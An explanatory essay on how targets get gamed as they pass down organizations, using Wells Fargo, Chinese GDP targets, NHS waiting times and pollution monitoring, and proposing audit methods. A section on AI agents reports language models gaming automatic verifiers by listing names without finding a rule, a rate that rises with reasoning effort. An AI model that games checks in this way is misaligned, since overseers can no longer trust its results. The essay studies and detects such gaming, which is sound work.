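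Other surveys had similar results. In an earlier survey by Sull and Rebecca Homkes, reported in Fortune (2015), only about a third of more than 11,000 senior managers could name their company's top three priorities. Tanilkan and colleagues surveyed 85 people, mostly IT practitioners in Norway, and also found that understanding of the goals worsened further down the hierarchy. These results are compatible with Ouchi's finding that output control passes down with little loss, because managers can pass a number down to the bottom of a hierarchy without passing down the reason for it.

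### Managers who blur goals on purpose

Some managers know exactly what they want from a subordinate but choose not to write it down. Nagy and Walsh (2024), in *Managerial Blurring of Employee Goals*, studied a multinational financial services company whose policies favoured specific goals. They called a goal specific if it defined the exact task, the desired outcome, a measurable quantity and a deadline. In a sample of 3,200 employees, only about a quarter of the goals were fully specified.

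Nagy and Walsh conducted 44 interviews with managers to find out why their goals were imprecise. Some managers lacked the skill to write precise goals, or circumstances made it difficult. Others deliberately blurred the goals, mainly to stay flexible when evaluating subordinates, but also to avoid conflict. How much managers blurred goals also depended on their attitudes to goals, the design of the appraisal system, and the nature of the organization, the task and the goal.

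Blurring a target may sometimes protect the original goal. If the support desk manager asks a worker to "handle difficult tickets better", the worker has no number to game, and the manager can reward them for spending three days on a single fault. This resembles the weak incentives that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when important work goes unmeasured. But a vague goal also lets the manager reward a friend, and the director can't easily tell whether a reward was deserved. The study covers only one company and only the managers' accounts, so it can't show which use is more common.

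### Wells Fargo's sales targets

At the American bank Wells Fargo, employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank's independent directors investigated and published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which their lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors had an interest in the outcome. In *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a critic called such investigations only nominally independent and noted that a leading adviser to shareholders had recommended votes against all four directors in charge.

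The bank measured its success by *cross-selling*, the number of products per household. Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the retail division, and Matthew Raphaelson, the planning chief, set annual goals for the number of products sold. Staff called these "50/50 plans" because head office expected only half the regions to meet them. Head office still passed the goals down to regions and branches, and ranked people at each level.

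| Level | How the target arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Region presidents | A regional sales goal and rankings | Generally 20–25 percent of the bonus requirements |
| District managers | Daily and monthly rankings, and in some regions several calls a day | One third of the bonus requirements |
| Branch bankers | A number of products to sell per day | Eligibility for any bonus and, after 2010, performance ratings |

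In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made eleven could earn $500. Over a quarter of about 63 working days, the two extra sales a day add up to 126, which earned the banker about $2 each. Bankers who broke the rules seldom mentioned the bonus and more often mentioned pressure. Many employees feared dismissal or damaging criticism if they missed their goals. The directors also concluded that pressure mattered more than pay.

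Senior managers rarely needed to order misconduct. The lawyers reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had left after investigations, and only nine included an accusation that a district manager had explicitly directed misconduct. Branch staff accused their branch managers much more often. One employee said everyone knew what a manager meant by "it's late in the day and we need a certain number of accounts". Another branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

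The bank also tracked the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. This *funding rate* fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. From 2010, the bank could cut district managers' bonuses if their rate fell below a threshold, which was 85 percent that year. Arizona's regional head told a district manager to stay above 87.5 percent, but warned of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". Some bankers moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look funded. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that might fit this pattern. Other employees entered false phone numbers so that the bank couldn't survey customers who might give a low score.

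The problem also grew each year, because sales that included worthless accounts became the baseline for the next year's goal, and employees had to open even more worthless accounts to reach it. Regional leaders pointed this out. At a meeting in August 2012, one participant asked Tolstedt to stop counting customers' additional checking accounts. Head office generally took such objections as attempts to bargain for lower goals.

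In catchball, too, a superior can dismiss a true warning as bargaining, because subordinates have a reason to ask for easier targets. One way to tell the two apart is to look at what the subordinate wants to change. A regional leader who offers to stop counting the easiest product while keeping the same sales target deserves to be believed, because the change would make their own job harder.

Executives couldn't have seen the problem in the cross-selling figure, because removing every unfunded or suspicious account lowers it by at most 0.04 products from a total of about 6. Other signs were clearer. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in one quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. When the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that the bank was dismissing about 1 percent of the division's employees each year for such violations, he took it as proof that the other 99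 percent were behaving properly, even though the 1 percent included only those the bank had caught. The board didn't learn until September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years. The bank dropped its product sales goals that autumn.

Tolstedt had understood the danger by 2004, when she wrote in an email to Stumpf that a bank that rewards staff for sales per day alone is "asking for trouble".

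### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents don't receive bonuses, but this may do less to keep them from gaming targets than it seems, since pay wasn't the main motive at Wells Fargo either. An agent trained to complete its task can face similar pressure when its brief requires it to reach a number.

Careers matter more when comparing people with AI agents. People propose easy targets, blur their subordinates' goals and hide bad news partly to protect their standing. An AI intermediary has no promotion to lose, so it may have less reason to do these things. Agents can also play catchball with almost no time or effort. But Lattimer and colleagues describe a tendency to agree that would make the exchange less useful, because a principal can't learn whether a target is sensible from an agent that accepts every target.

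Fatigue limits how much damage people can do. A banker can open only so many accounts in a day, whereas software can run all night. Improper methods also spread slowly at Wells Fargo, as employees moved between branches and taught them to new colleagues, but agents built on the same model might all find the same shortcut on the first day.

Local knowledge is harder to replace. Self-control in Drucker's sense depends on subordinates knowing their work well, and Wells Fargo's regional leaders objected because they had seen what the goals did in their branches. An agent that starts each task with only its brief is more like a new employee at that bank, where annual turnover reached 41 percent and many branch staff had little experience. The support desk could reduce this disadvantage by giving the agent access to old tickets and complaints and asking it to look for cases where the one-day rule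 left a customer without a solution.

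## What happened to China's growth targets on the way down

Wells Fargo is a single company, and few organizations publish the targets they set at each level. China's governments publish both their targets and their results. Their main target is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Every level uses this measure and changes only the number, unlike at the support desk, where each level replaced the measure it received with a new one.

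### Five levels and one measure

China has four levels of government below the central one: 31 provinces (including a few regions and large cities with the same rank), 333 cities, 2,862 counties, and the townships. The central government announces a national growth target each March. Each lower level sets its own target after talks with the level above. These targets were mandatory under the planned economy but are now only guidelines.

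Officials still take growth targets seriously because the level of government above them decides who gets promoted. MERICS, a German research institute, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 60 studies in which economic performance had the strongest correlation with promotion. In *Growth at the Margin*, Chen (2025) followed the careers of more than 1,600 city party secretaries. Each additional percentage point of growth relative to the city's target raised the chance of promotion by 9 to 10 percent.

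Lower levels of government usually set higher growth targets than the levels above them, a pattern called *top-down amplification*. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that provinces' five-year targets were typically 10 to 30 percent above the central one, although some of its figures fall outside this range. For 2011 to 2015, the central government aimed for 7 percent a year and the average province for 10.7, or 53 percent more. City targets were generally 2 to 3 percentage points higher than provincial ones, but this gap had shrunk to half a point by 2015. The table combines the first paper's averages for annual targets with the national growth rates, as first announced, from *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025).

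| Year | National target | Average provincial target | Average city target | National growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 6.9% |

In 2012, the country slightly exceeded its national target, but the average city was aiming for growth 5.5 points faster than the country achieved.

### A contest with fewer rivals at each level

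Li and colleagues explain amplification with a model of officials competing for promotion. The central leader sets a target for the provincial leaders, who each set one for the city leaders in their province. Officials at every level choose how much effort to put into growth and, all else equal, prefer to put in less. In each contest, one official wins a promotion. An official's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of all the scores.

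The score rises with growth, and the model's main assumption is that a higher target makes the score more sensitive to growth. Suppose two cities grow by 10 and 9 percent, and the score is growth minus the target. With a target of 5 percent, the scores are 5 and 4, so the faster city's leader has a 56 percent chance of promotion. With a target of 8 percent, the scores are 2 and 1, and the chance rises to 67 percent. Because the same lead in growth improves the chance of promotion more when the target is higher, both leaders work harder.

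But if the target is too high, the effort costs more than the chance of promotion is worth, and some officials stop trying. The best target is therefore the highest one at which everyone still competes. Let *k* be the number of equal rivals, V the value of a promotion, x an official's effort and ½cx² its cost. Let e be the percentage by which the score rises when growth rises by 1 percent. Each official increases their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which gives

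(k − 1) × V × e = k² × c × x².

Each has a 1/k chance of winning, so they keep competing only while V/k is at least ½cx². At the best target, the two are equal. Substituting this into the first equation leaves

e = 2k/(k − 1).

Officials with fewer rivals have a better chance of promotion and will tolerate a more demanding target. With 31 rivals, e is 2.07, and with 10 it is 2.22. Since e rises with the target, a provincial leader with ten cities should set a higher target than a central leader with 31 provinces. The average city has eight or nine counties, so a city leader should set a higher target still.

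The model correctly predicts that targets rise at each lower level of government, but its simplest version predicts much smaller differences than the real ones. If the score is growth minus the target, plus any constant, and growth is 10 percent, provincial targets should exceed the central one by about 0.3 percentage points, and city targets should exceed provincial ones by only about 0.1. Li and colleagues note that amplification can also arise if promotion depends more on growth at the top than lower down, so the number of rivals may not explain all of it.

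### Testing the contest against other motives

Li and colleagues tested the main assumption on 517 contests among city leaders from 2003 to 2014. After adjusting for officials' age, education and experience, they found that faster growth improved the chance of promotion, and did so more when the provincial target was higher. Without these adjustments, the effect of growth was too small to distinguish from zero.

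They then checked whether provinces with more rival cities set lower targets. The total number of cities made little difference, but many small cities have no real chance of producing a winner. When the researchers counted only the largest cities, which together produce 70 percent of a province's GDP, each additional city was associated with a five-year target 0.13 points lower. A province might also create more cities because it is growing, which would distort the comparison. To reduce this distortion, they used the number of cities in 1956 to predict the present number, and the estimated reduction per city grew to 0.18 points.

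The model also predicts higher targets where growth becomes easier to produce. Provinces covered by two large development programmes, in the west from 2000 and the northeast from 2006, raised their targets by roughly 9 to 16 percent relative to other provinces. Li and colleagues don't claim that the programmes caused this, because the government may have chosen these regions and dates for reasons that also affected targets.

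Local governments didn't seem to be setting high targets to attract money from above, since those with higher targets didn't receive larger transfers. Officials didn't seem to be doing it to show loyalty either, since setting a higher target for their own city didn't improve their chance of promotion.

Neither test rules out a simpler motive that Chang and colleagues describe, leaving a margin for failure. If the central government expects about 6 percent growth from a province, the province can announce a target of 7, miss it and still satisfy the central government. A team leader at the support desk might likewise ask for 98 percent of tickets to be closed within a day because the manager wants 95. If every level adds a margin, the target rises even when nobody wants more than the original.

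In a comment on *Taming Cycles*, the economist David Yang says the motives for high local targets are largely unknown. He also asks why targets don't rise without limit, and infers that officials must face some penalty for missing their own. Chen's result suggests such a penalty, because at any rate of growth, a higher target leaves a city further short of it.

### What local governments did about a shortfall

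A local government that falls behind its growth target during the year can start building a road, a subway line or an industrial district, and many keep projects in reserve for this purpose. China's accounting rules let them count part of a project's value while it is still under construction, so the project can raise that year's GDP even if hardly anyone ever uses it.

Chang and colleagues measured this response in provinces from 2004 to 2022. For each percentage point that growth fell short of the target, infrastructure investment rose by an extra 0.4 percent of the province's GDP. They held actual growth constant, so in effect they compared provinces that grew equally fast but had set different targets. This makes it less likely that the extra spending was just a reaction to a weak economy.

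The money came partly from urban land, which the state owns but only local governments can sell. A one-point shortfall was associated with extra land sales worth 0.07 percent of a city's GDP. Debt rose much more, by 0.76 percent of GDP, mostly through companies that borrow on a local government's behalf and keep the debt off its books. The central government had relaxed its limits on such borrowing during the 2008 financial crisis. Debt may have risen more than infrastructure spending because cities also paid for subsidies and, in some cases, corrupt projects. However, the two estimates come from different levels of government and different years.

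From 2011 to 2019, city targets exceeded actual growth by a total of 18.4 percentage points. Multiplying this by 0.76 gives additional debt equal to 14 percent of GDP. Chang and colleagues call the estimate conservative because it leaves out borrowing by cities that met their targets.

The 14 percent could be too high for other reasons. The 18.4 points come from comparing city targets with *national* growth, but the 0.76 is based on each city's own reported growth. Cities' reported growth fell short of their targets by an average of only 0.3 points a year over the whole period studied. The debt data begin in 2015, so the calculation assumes that cities responded the same way in earlier years. The 14 percent is best read as a rough indication that the debt was large.

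### Whether growth still tracked prosperity

Chang and colleagues argue that the system should be judged by whether GDP growth raises household incomes, consumption and living standards. To see how well growth served as a proxy for prosperity, they compared it with three other measures in 2002–2008 and 2011–2019, leaving out the years of crisis and stimulus in between. Productivity here means output beyond what additional workers and capital would explain.

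| Measure compared with local GDP growth | Coefficient, 2002–2008 | Coefficient, 2011–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth of listed firms | 1.77 | −0.07 |
| Growth in retail sales | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Productivity | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In the first period, an additional point of provincial growth went with 1.77 points of additional revenue growth at firms with headquarters there, and 0.90 points in retail sales. In the second period, both links were close to zero. (The productivity figures use a different scale and can't be compared with the other two.)

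These estimates are imprecise, however. Assuming the two periods are independent samples, the drop for firm revenue is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The drops for retail sales and productivity are 1.6 and 1.0 times their standard errors, so either could plausibly be chance. For retail sales, the later data are compatible with any coefficient from about −0.6 to 0.7. The link probably weakened, but it is much less clear that it disappeared.

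### A higher target, more pressure and a weaker proxy

These results involve a higher target, harder optimization and a weaker proxy, but each did not necessarily cause the next. Amplification alone doesn't seem to have made GDP growth a worse measure. Before 2010, average city targets were already about 4 points above the national one, yet GDP growth was still associated with higher revenue and retail sales. Amplification is also different from a carry-over factor above 1, which concerns errors in what a target rewards rather than how high it is.

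Before 2008, provinces usually beat their growth targets, so the targets put little pressure on them. Afterwards, growth fell quickly but local targets came down slowly (the *ratchet effect*), and more places fell short. Provinces responded to a shortfall of a given size about as strongly as before, but they now had more shortfalls to respond to, and borrowing was easier.

It is harder to show that this pressure weakened the proxy. Infrastructure built to meet a target may add little to firms' revenue, and local borrowing may leave less credit for private companies. But the boom also ended in these years. Chang and colleagues cite International Monetary Fund figures showing that factories used 80 percent of their capacity in 2007 and only 60 percent in 2011. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, commenting on the paper, puts more weight on falling returns to real estate and infrastructure after years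 of overbuilding. Those returns could have fallen without any targets, although pressure to meet targets may have encouraged the overbuilding. Another discussant, Wendy Edelberg, raised the possibility that long-term projects hadn't paid off yet.

Like the before-and-after studies of management by objectives, this comparison has no control group. A stronger test would be to check whether the proxy weakened most in the provinces furthest behind their targets. If it weakened equally everywhere, the end of the boom would be the more likely cause.

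False reporting is another possible cause. Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin all admitted inflating their figures. Chen also found 1.5 to 2 times as many cities just above their targets as one would expect if cities had no incentive to reach them. Cities could produce this pattern by raising output or by adjusting the statistics.

To distinguish real output from invented output, Chen examined more than 300,000 annual records of manufacturing firms. In cities that had just met their targets, firms reported a jump in output, and their energy use and emissions jumped too. Firms have less reason to invent energy use than output, though officials can also falsify pollution readings. Chen concludes that over 80 percent of the jump in output was real. Li and colleagues found that electricity consumption grew faster in provinces with higher targets, but provinces that expect to grow quickly may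 set higher targets.

Chen found that inventories also rose, which means that firms made goods they hadn't sold. The output was real but not necessarily useful. An auditor who checked only whether the factories had produced the goods would have found nothing wrong.

### The targets in 2026

The central government has tried to reduce the pressure. In 2014, President Xi Jinping called for a "new normal" of slower growth, with less weight on GDP in officials' evaluations. The following year, some provinces set annual targets below the national one for the first time since at least 1997. For 2026, the government set a target of 4.5 to 5 percent, the lowest since 1991, according to Michigan Public's *China sets a lower economic growth target of 4.5% to 5%* (2026).

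Amplification has almost disappeared between the national and provincial levels. Shanghai Information Office's *What can we learn from China’s provincial-level GDP targets?* (2026) reports that the average provincial target, weighted by economic size, exceeded the national one by 0.67 percentage points over the past decade. In 2026 the average is 5.0 percent, the top of the national range. In 2025, 16 of the 31 provinces missed their targets, and none raised its target for 2026.

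The Communist Party also ran a campaign from February to July to change officials' idea of good performance. Xi warned that those who "escalate targets layer by layer" would be held accountable, according to China Daily's *Xi Focus*. Asia Society's *China 5* reports that several provinces have hinted they will include people's livelihoods in official reviews, but growth targets remain. Some local officials are unsure how to reconcile those targets with the new, vaguer criteria, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's pivot from GDP obsession sparks cadre confusion*. If the new criteria are too vague to guide a decision, officials may keep pursuing the growth target because it is the only measure they can calculate.

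The economy grew by 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, within the target range, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery fell by 7.2 percent over the same months, according to Li Xuanmin's *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year* (2026). This time, a surge in investment can't explain how the country stayed on target. Real disposable income per person rose by 4.4 percent, nearly as fast as GDP, but retail sales of consumer goods rose by only 1.1 percent.

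## Detecting that a target no longer tracks the goal

Economists saw that GDP growth had become a weaker proxy only when they went back over nearly two decades of data. The owner of a support desk needs to notice such a change much sooner and to know which handover to repair. Some signs appear in records the company already keeps, while others must be measured by someone outside the chain.

### Results bunched just inside a threshold

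Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 percent at first and has been 95 percent since 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) plots the waiting times for 24.7 million visits and shows a very large spike just before four hours. Data from a major American hospital had no such spike.

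To measure the target's effect, they estimated what the curve would have looked like without it. They counted patients in ten-minute bins, fitted a smooth curve to the bins before 180 minutes and after 400, and used it to fill in the gap. Relative to this fitted curve, the surplus of patients before the four-hour mark should equal the deficit after it. By this estimate, the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes on average. Gruber and colleagues (2019) later revised the figure to 21.

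The support desk manager can plot closing times in the same way. A spike at 23 hours would show that the limit influences when tickets close, but not that customers are worse off. In the English hospitals, doctors admitted more patients to meet the limit. Many of these admissions seem to have been placeholders, since they led to no significant increase in inpatient treatment. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among affected patients, which the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The fall was largest for the severe diagnoses whose waits shortened most, so faster treatment probably explains it.

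The manager therefore checks the quality of the tickets in the spike next. Slow tickets tend to be harder, so the fair comparison is with tickets closed a little earlier or later. Suppose customers reopen 15 percent of the tickets closed after 20 hours and 18 percent of those closed after 28, but 45 percent of those closed in the last hour before the limit. Difficulty can't explain that jump, so the workers are probably closing unsolved tickets to meet the limit.

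Plotting each team separately helps locate the fault. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* reports that in 2007–08 some hospital trusts treated most patients quickly and had no rush near the deadline, while others squeezed a substantial proportion into the last ten minutes. If only one of the desk's teams has a spike, the manager should look at how that team works. If they all do, the limit is the more likely cause.

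The percentage of cases that meet a target doesn't show such patterns or anything that happens beyond the threshold. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), hospitals met the four-hour target for 74.9 percent of visits in 2025–26. The share of patients who waited 12 hours or more had risen from around 3 percent before the pandemic to around 10 percent. Full wards explain part of this rise, but hospitals also gain nothing by hurrying once the deadline has passed, just like workers under the one-day limit. Patient Safety Learning reports that NHS England, which runs the health service, planned to reach an interim target of 78 percent partly by concentrating on "near miss" breaches.

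### A jump when someone else does the measuring

Bunching reveals manipulation only near a threshold. Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Researchers found suspicious patterns around the cutoff for a clean day, but they couldn't tell whether cities also falsified other readings. Then, mostly in 2013 and 2014, the government connected the stations to a system that transmits readings automatically in real time.

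*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings from just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level reported afterwards.

They also ruled out several innocent explanations. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, and neither the weather nor satellite measurements of haze changed abruptly on the day of the switch. Sulphur dioxide, which seldom affected the index used to judge cities, had no statistically significant jump. The method can also identify which cities misreported. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a significant jump in PM10, and underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

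At the support desk, someone outside the teams could decide whether a ticket counts as closed, instead of the teams themselves, using the same rule as before. If the company switches one team at a time, on random dates, a sudden drop in a team's closures on its switch date points to false reports by that team. If there is no drop, the reports were honest, but the target may still be a bad one.

### A widening gap from an independent measure

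In 2016, China's central government put six private firms in charge of the pollution monitoring stations. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began to award other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. Among cities and firms that did business at some point, the reform raised the probability of such a contract in a given quarter by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5 percent. After a city signed one, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 percent less pollution, but satellite measurements didn't change.

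Satellites are a good check because nobody rewards a city for what they record. However, Yang (2026), in a discussion of the paper, points out that the satellite data cover areas about 10 kilometres across. A city that moved polluting work a few kilometres away from a station would produce the same pattern without falsifying anything. Something similar had happened after monitoring was automated. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that pollution fell 3.2 percent near automated monitors relative to areas farther away. A widening gap therefore shows that the target is improving faster than the goal it stands for, but not how the agents achieved this.

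The second measure has to be independent of the target. Fisman and colleagues rejected a more detailed satellite dataset because its makers had built it partly from station readings. The support desk could count the customers whose program still reports the same error two weeks after their ticket closes. This count covers only faults that produce an error message, but workers can't improve it by closing tickets sooner.

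A constant gap may only mean that the two measures cover different things. If the gap starts to widen in March, for example, the owner should find out what changed around then. Plotting every level's target against the independent measure also helps locate the fault, which probably lies just below the last target that still moves with that measure.

Missing data can also be a warning. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* finds that an air monitor in Jersey City, which local officials were suspected of shutting down deliberately, took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The owner could check whether the desk sends fewer surveys in weeks with a server outage.

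### Checks that an AI agent hasn't seen

With AI agents, you can check the same work twice, once in a way the agent expects and once in a way it doesn't. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find the rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An automatic checker then tests whether the answer sorts the trains correctly. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

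Helff and colleagues therefore checked each answer a second time with the same trains renamed. A real rule passes both checks, but a list of names passes only the first. In 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 took this kind of shortcut 4 times, and the smaller GPT-5 nano took it 368 times. Models whose training hadn't rewarded them for passing automatic checks never took it.

They also trained two copies of a small model that differed only in the checker that rewarded them. With the ordinary checker, the scores on the two checks diverged about halfway through training, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The rates come from one kind of puzzle and from models released by 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents take shortcuts, but the method works for other tasks.

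To build such a check, the tester changes only details that shouldn't matter. If an AI agent diagnoses support tickets, the tester can swap the customer's name and the invoice number and reorder the sentences. A sound diagnosis should stay the same. In a chain of agents, the tester can give each agent a sound brief and run both checks on its output separately, so that errors from further up the chain don't count against it.

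### An audit of 200 tickets

The company can also judge cases directly against the owner's goal. It could draw 200 random tickets from those that closed six months ago, so unhappy customers have had time to leave. A reviewer who knows the product would read each ticket, phone the customer and rate from 0 to 10 how fully the desk solved the problem. The reviewer would not see the survey score or closing time before rating. At half an hour per ticket, this would take 100 hours.

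The company then correlates the ratings with a measure of each level's target. The results here are invented.

| Who received the target | Measure for each ticket | Correlation with the rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Change in the customer's number of licences | 0.70 | 0.036 |
| Manager | Survey score | 0.62 | 0.044 |
| Workers | Speed of closing | 0.15 | 0.069 |

For a correlation r and n tickets, the standard error is roughly (1 − r²)/√n. At 0.70 this gives 0.51/14.1, or 0.036, so the true correlation probably lies between 0.63 and 0.77. The drop from 0.70 to 0.62 could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.057. The drop from 0.62 to 0.15 is almost six times its standard error. The hop at fault is therefore the last one, where the manager turned satisfaction into speed. (These two calculations treat the errors as independent.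 Since all three correlations come from the same tickets, it is more accurate to resample the 200 tickets many times and see how much each difference varies.)

The table uses graded measures because yes-or-no measures can mislead. If every ticket meets the one-day limit, "closed within a day" doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything. If one customer in ten cancels, a yes-or-no record of cancellations can't correlate more strongly than about 0.58 with normally distributed ratings, even if the customers who cancel are exactly those with the lowest ratings. Customers add or drop licences more often than they cancel, so the number of licences is a finer measure.

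If only 60 of the 200 customers replied to the survey, the standard error of the manager's correlation rises from 0.044 to about 0.08. The manager can use the reviewer's ratings to check whether the customers who didn't reply fared worse than those who did.

Inconsistent ratings are less of a problem for locating the fault. If a fifth of the variation in the ratings is random error, every correlation is multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.89, and the large drop stays in the same place. A second reviewer could rate 50 of the tickets to estimate this error.

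A low correlation doesn't prove that the one-day limit causes the harm, since hard tickets might be both slower and less often solved. To find out, the manager could exempt a random half of new tickets from the limit for a month and have the reviewer rate samples from both halves.

### What the sample misses

An audit of 200 tickets will probably miss rare disasters. If one ticket in a thousand ends with a customer losing all their data, the sample has an 82 percent chance of containing no such case. Even if the reviewer finds none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent, or 600 of the desk's 40,000 tickets a year. The company should look for these cases separately, for example by reading every refund request and legal complaint.

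The sample also reflects only how hard the workers currently try to raise their scores. A proxy with heavy-tailed errors may fail only when someone searches much harder for a high score. Helff and colleagues found a related effect when they varied how much reasoning GPT-5 mini did before answering. It took no shortcuts at the low setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, so a test at the low setting would have found nothing wrong. Before the company gives an AI agent more computing time or raises a bonus, it should repeat the audit on a small scale under the new conditions. It should also review the highest-scoring cases, where a failure is likely to appear first.

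### Why an audit wears out

The reviewer's rating is a proxy too, and workers will adapt to it once they know that managers judge them by it. They may behave well only during the audit. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air monitors run on a fixed schedule of one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* uses satellite data to show that the air is significantly worse on the other five days, because polluting activity drops when the monitors are on. Agents may also improve only what the auditor examines, as the Chinese cities did near their monitors, or win over the auditor.

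The support desk can prevent some of this by choosing which tickets to audit after they close and not announcing when. The reviewer should change some of the questions each time, and managers should use the results mainly to correct targets, since ranking workers by their ratings would give them a reason to game the new measure. A small second audit, with a different reviewer and method, can show when the main one has stopped tracking the goal. If ratings rise only in the main audit, the company needs to replace it. None of this helps if the auditor gains from a good result.

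Training can adapt AI agents to an audit even if they don't know about it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that models and their evaluators often develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other. Helff and colleagues could safely use their stricter check as a training reward because an answer that only lists names fails when the names are changed. Few real tasks have such an exact check, so developers should usually keep the checks they use for audits out of training.

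Choosing between agents by their audit results also makes the audit less reliable, because the best score is partly luck, as it was when the director ranked teams by satisfaction. If a company tests 20 versions of an agent on 200 tickets each, and every version has a true solve rate of 80 percent, the best will score about 85 percent. The company should test the winner again on fresh tickets.

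## Reducing target gaming down a chain of command

An organization that abolishes its targets to stop gaming might also lose real improvements. England's National Health Service (NHS) saw a lot of both in the early 2000s. From 2001, the government published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services. Managers of trusts that missed their key targets risked public shaming and dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, compare the system with Soviet planning and call it "targets and terror".

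The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

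But a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Officially, hospitals met the four-hour target for 96 percent of emergency patients in 2004–05, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said it had been met for them. The survey figure was still up from 69 percent two years earlier, so part of the improvement was probably real. Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much, because nobody systematically audited the official figures, and many of them came from the trusts themselves.

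### Auditors whom someone else pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year, but they choose and pay the auditor themselves. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for work that would cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants had particle emissions from boiler chimneys between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. Independent engineers who repeated the measurements found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

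Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a reform in a trial of 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor by lot, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

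Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this false reporting by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced it most. Some false reporting remained. Auditors put 39 percent of the particle readings just inside the limit, where the colleges found 14 percent.

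The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could simply pocket the higher fee if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own auditors. A company that copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same result.

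This remedy works best at the bottom of a chain, where a second person can repeat the measurement. At the support desk, an auditor can phone customers and ask whether the program works. The owner, not the manager, should choose and pay that auditor. Higher up, an auditor can recount the cancellations but can't easily check the director's explanation for them.

### Ratings from outside the chain

Superiors seldom inspect when inspections are expensive. *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model to show why cheaper inspections can achieve more than harsher penalties.

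Suppose an inspection costs a central government $100 and recovers $500 if it finds a violation. Inspecting pays only if more than 20 percent of local governments break the rule, so violations settle at about that rate. If the penalty doubles, half as many inspections are enough to deter violations, so the central government inspects half as often and violations stay at 20 percent. If an inspection costs $50 instead of $100, violations fall to 10 percent.

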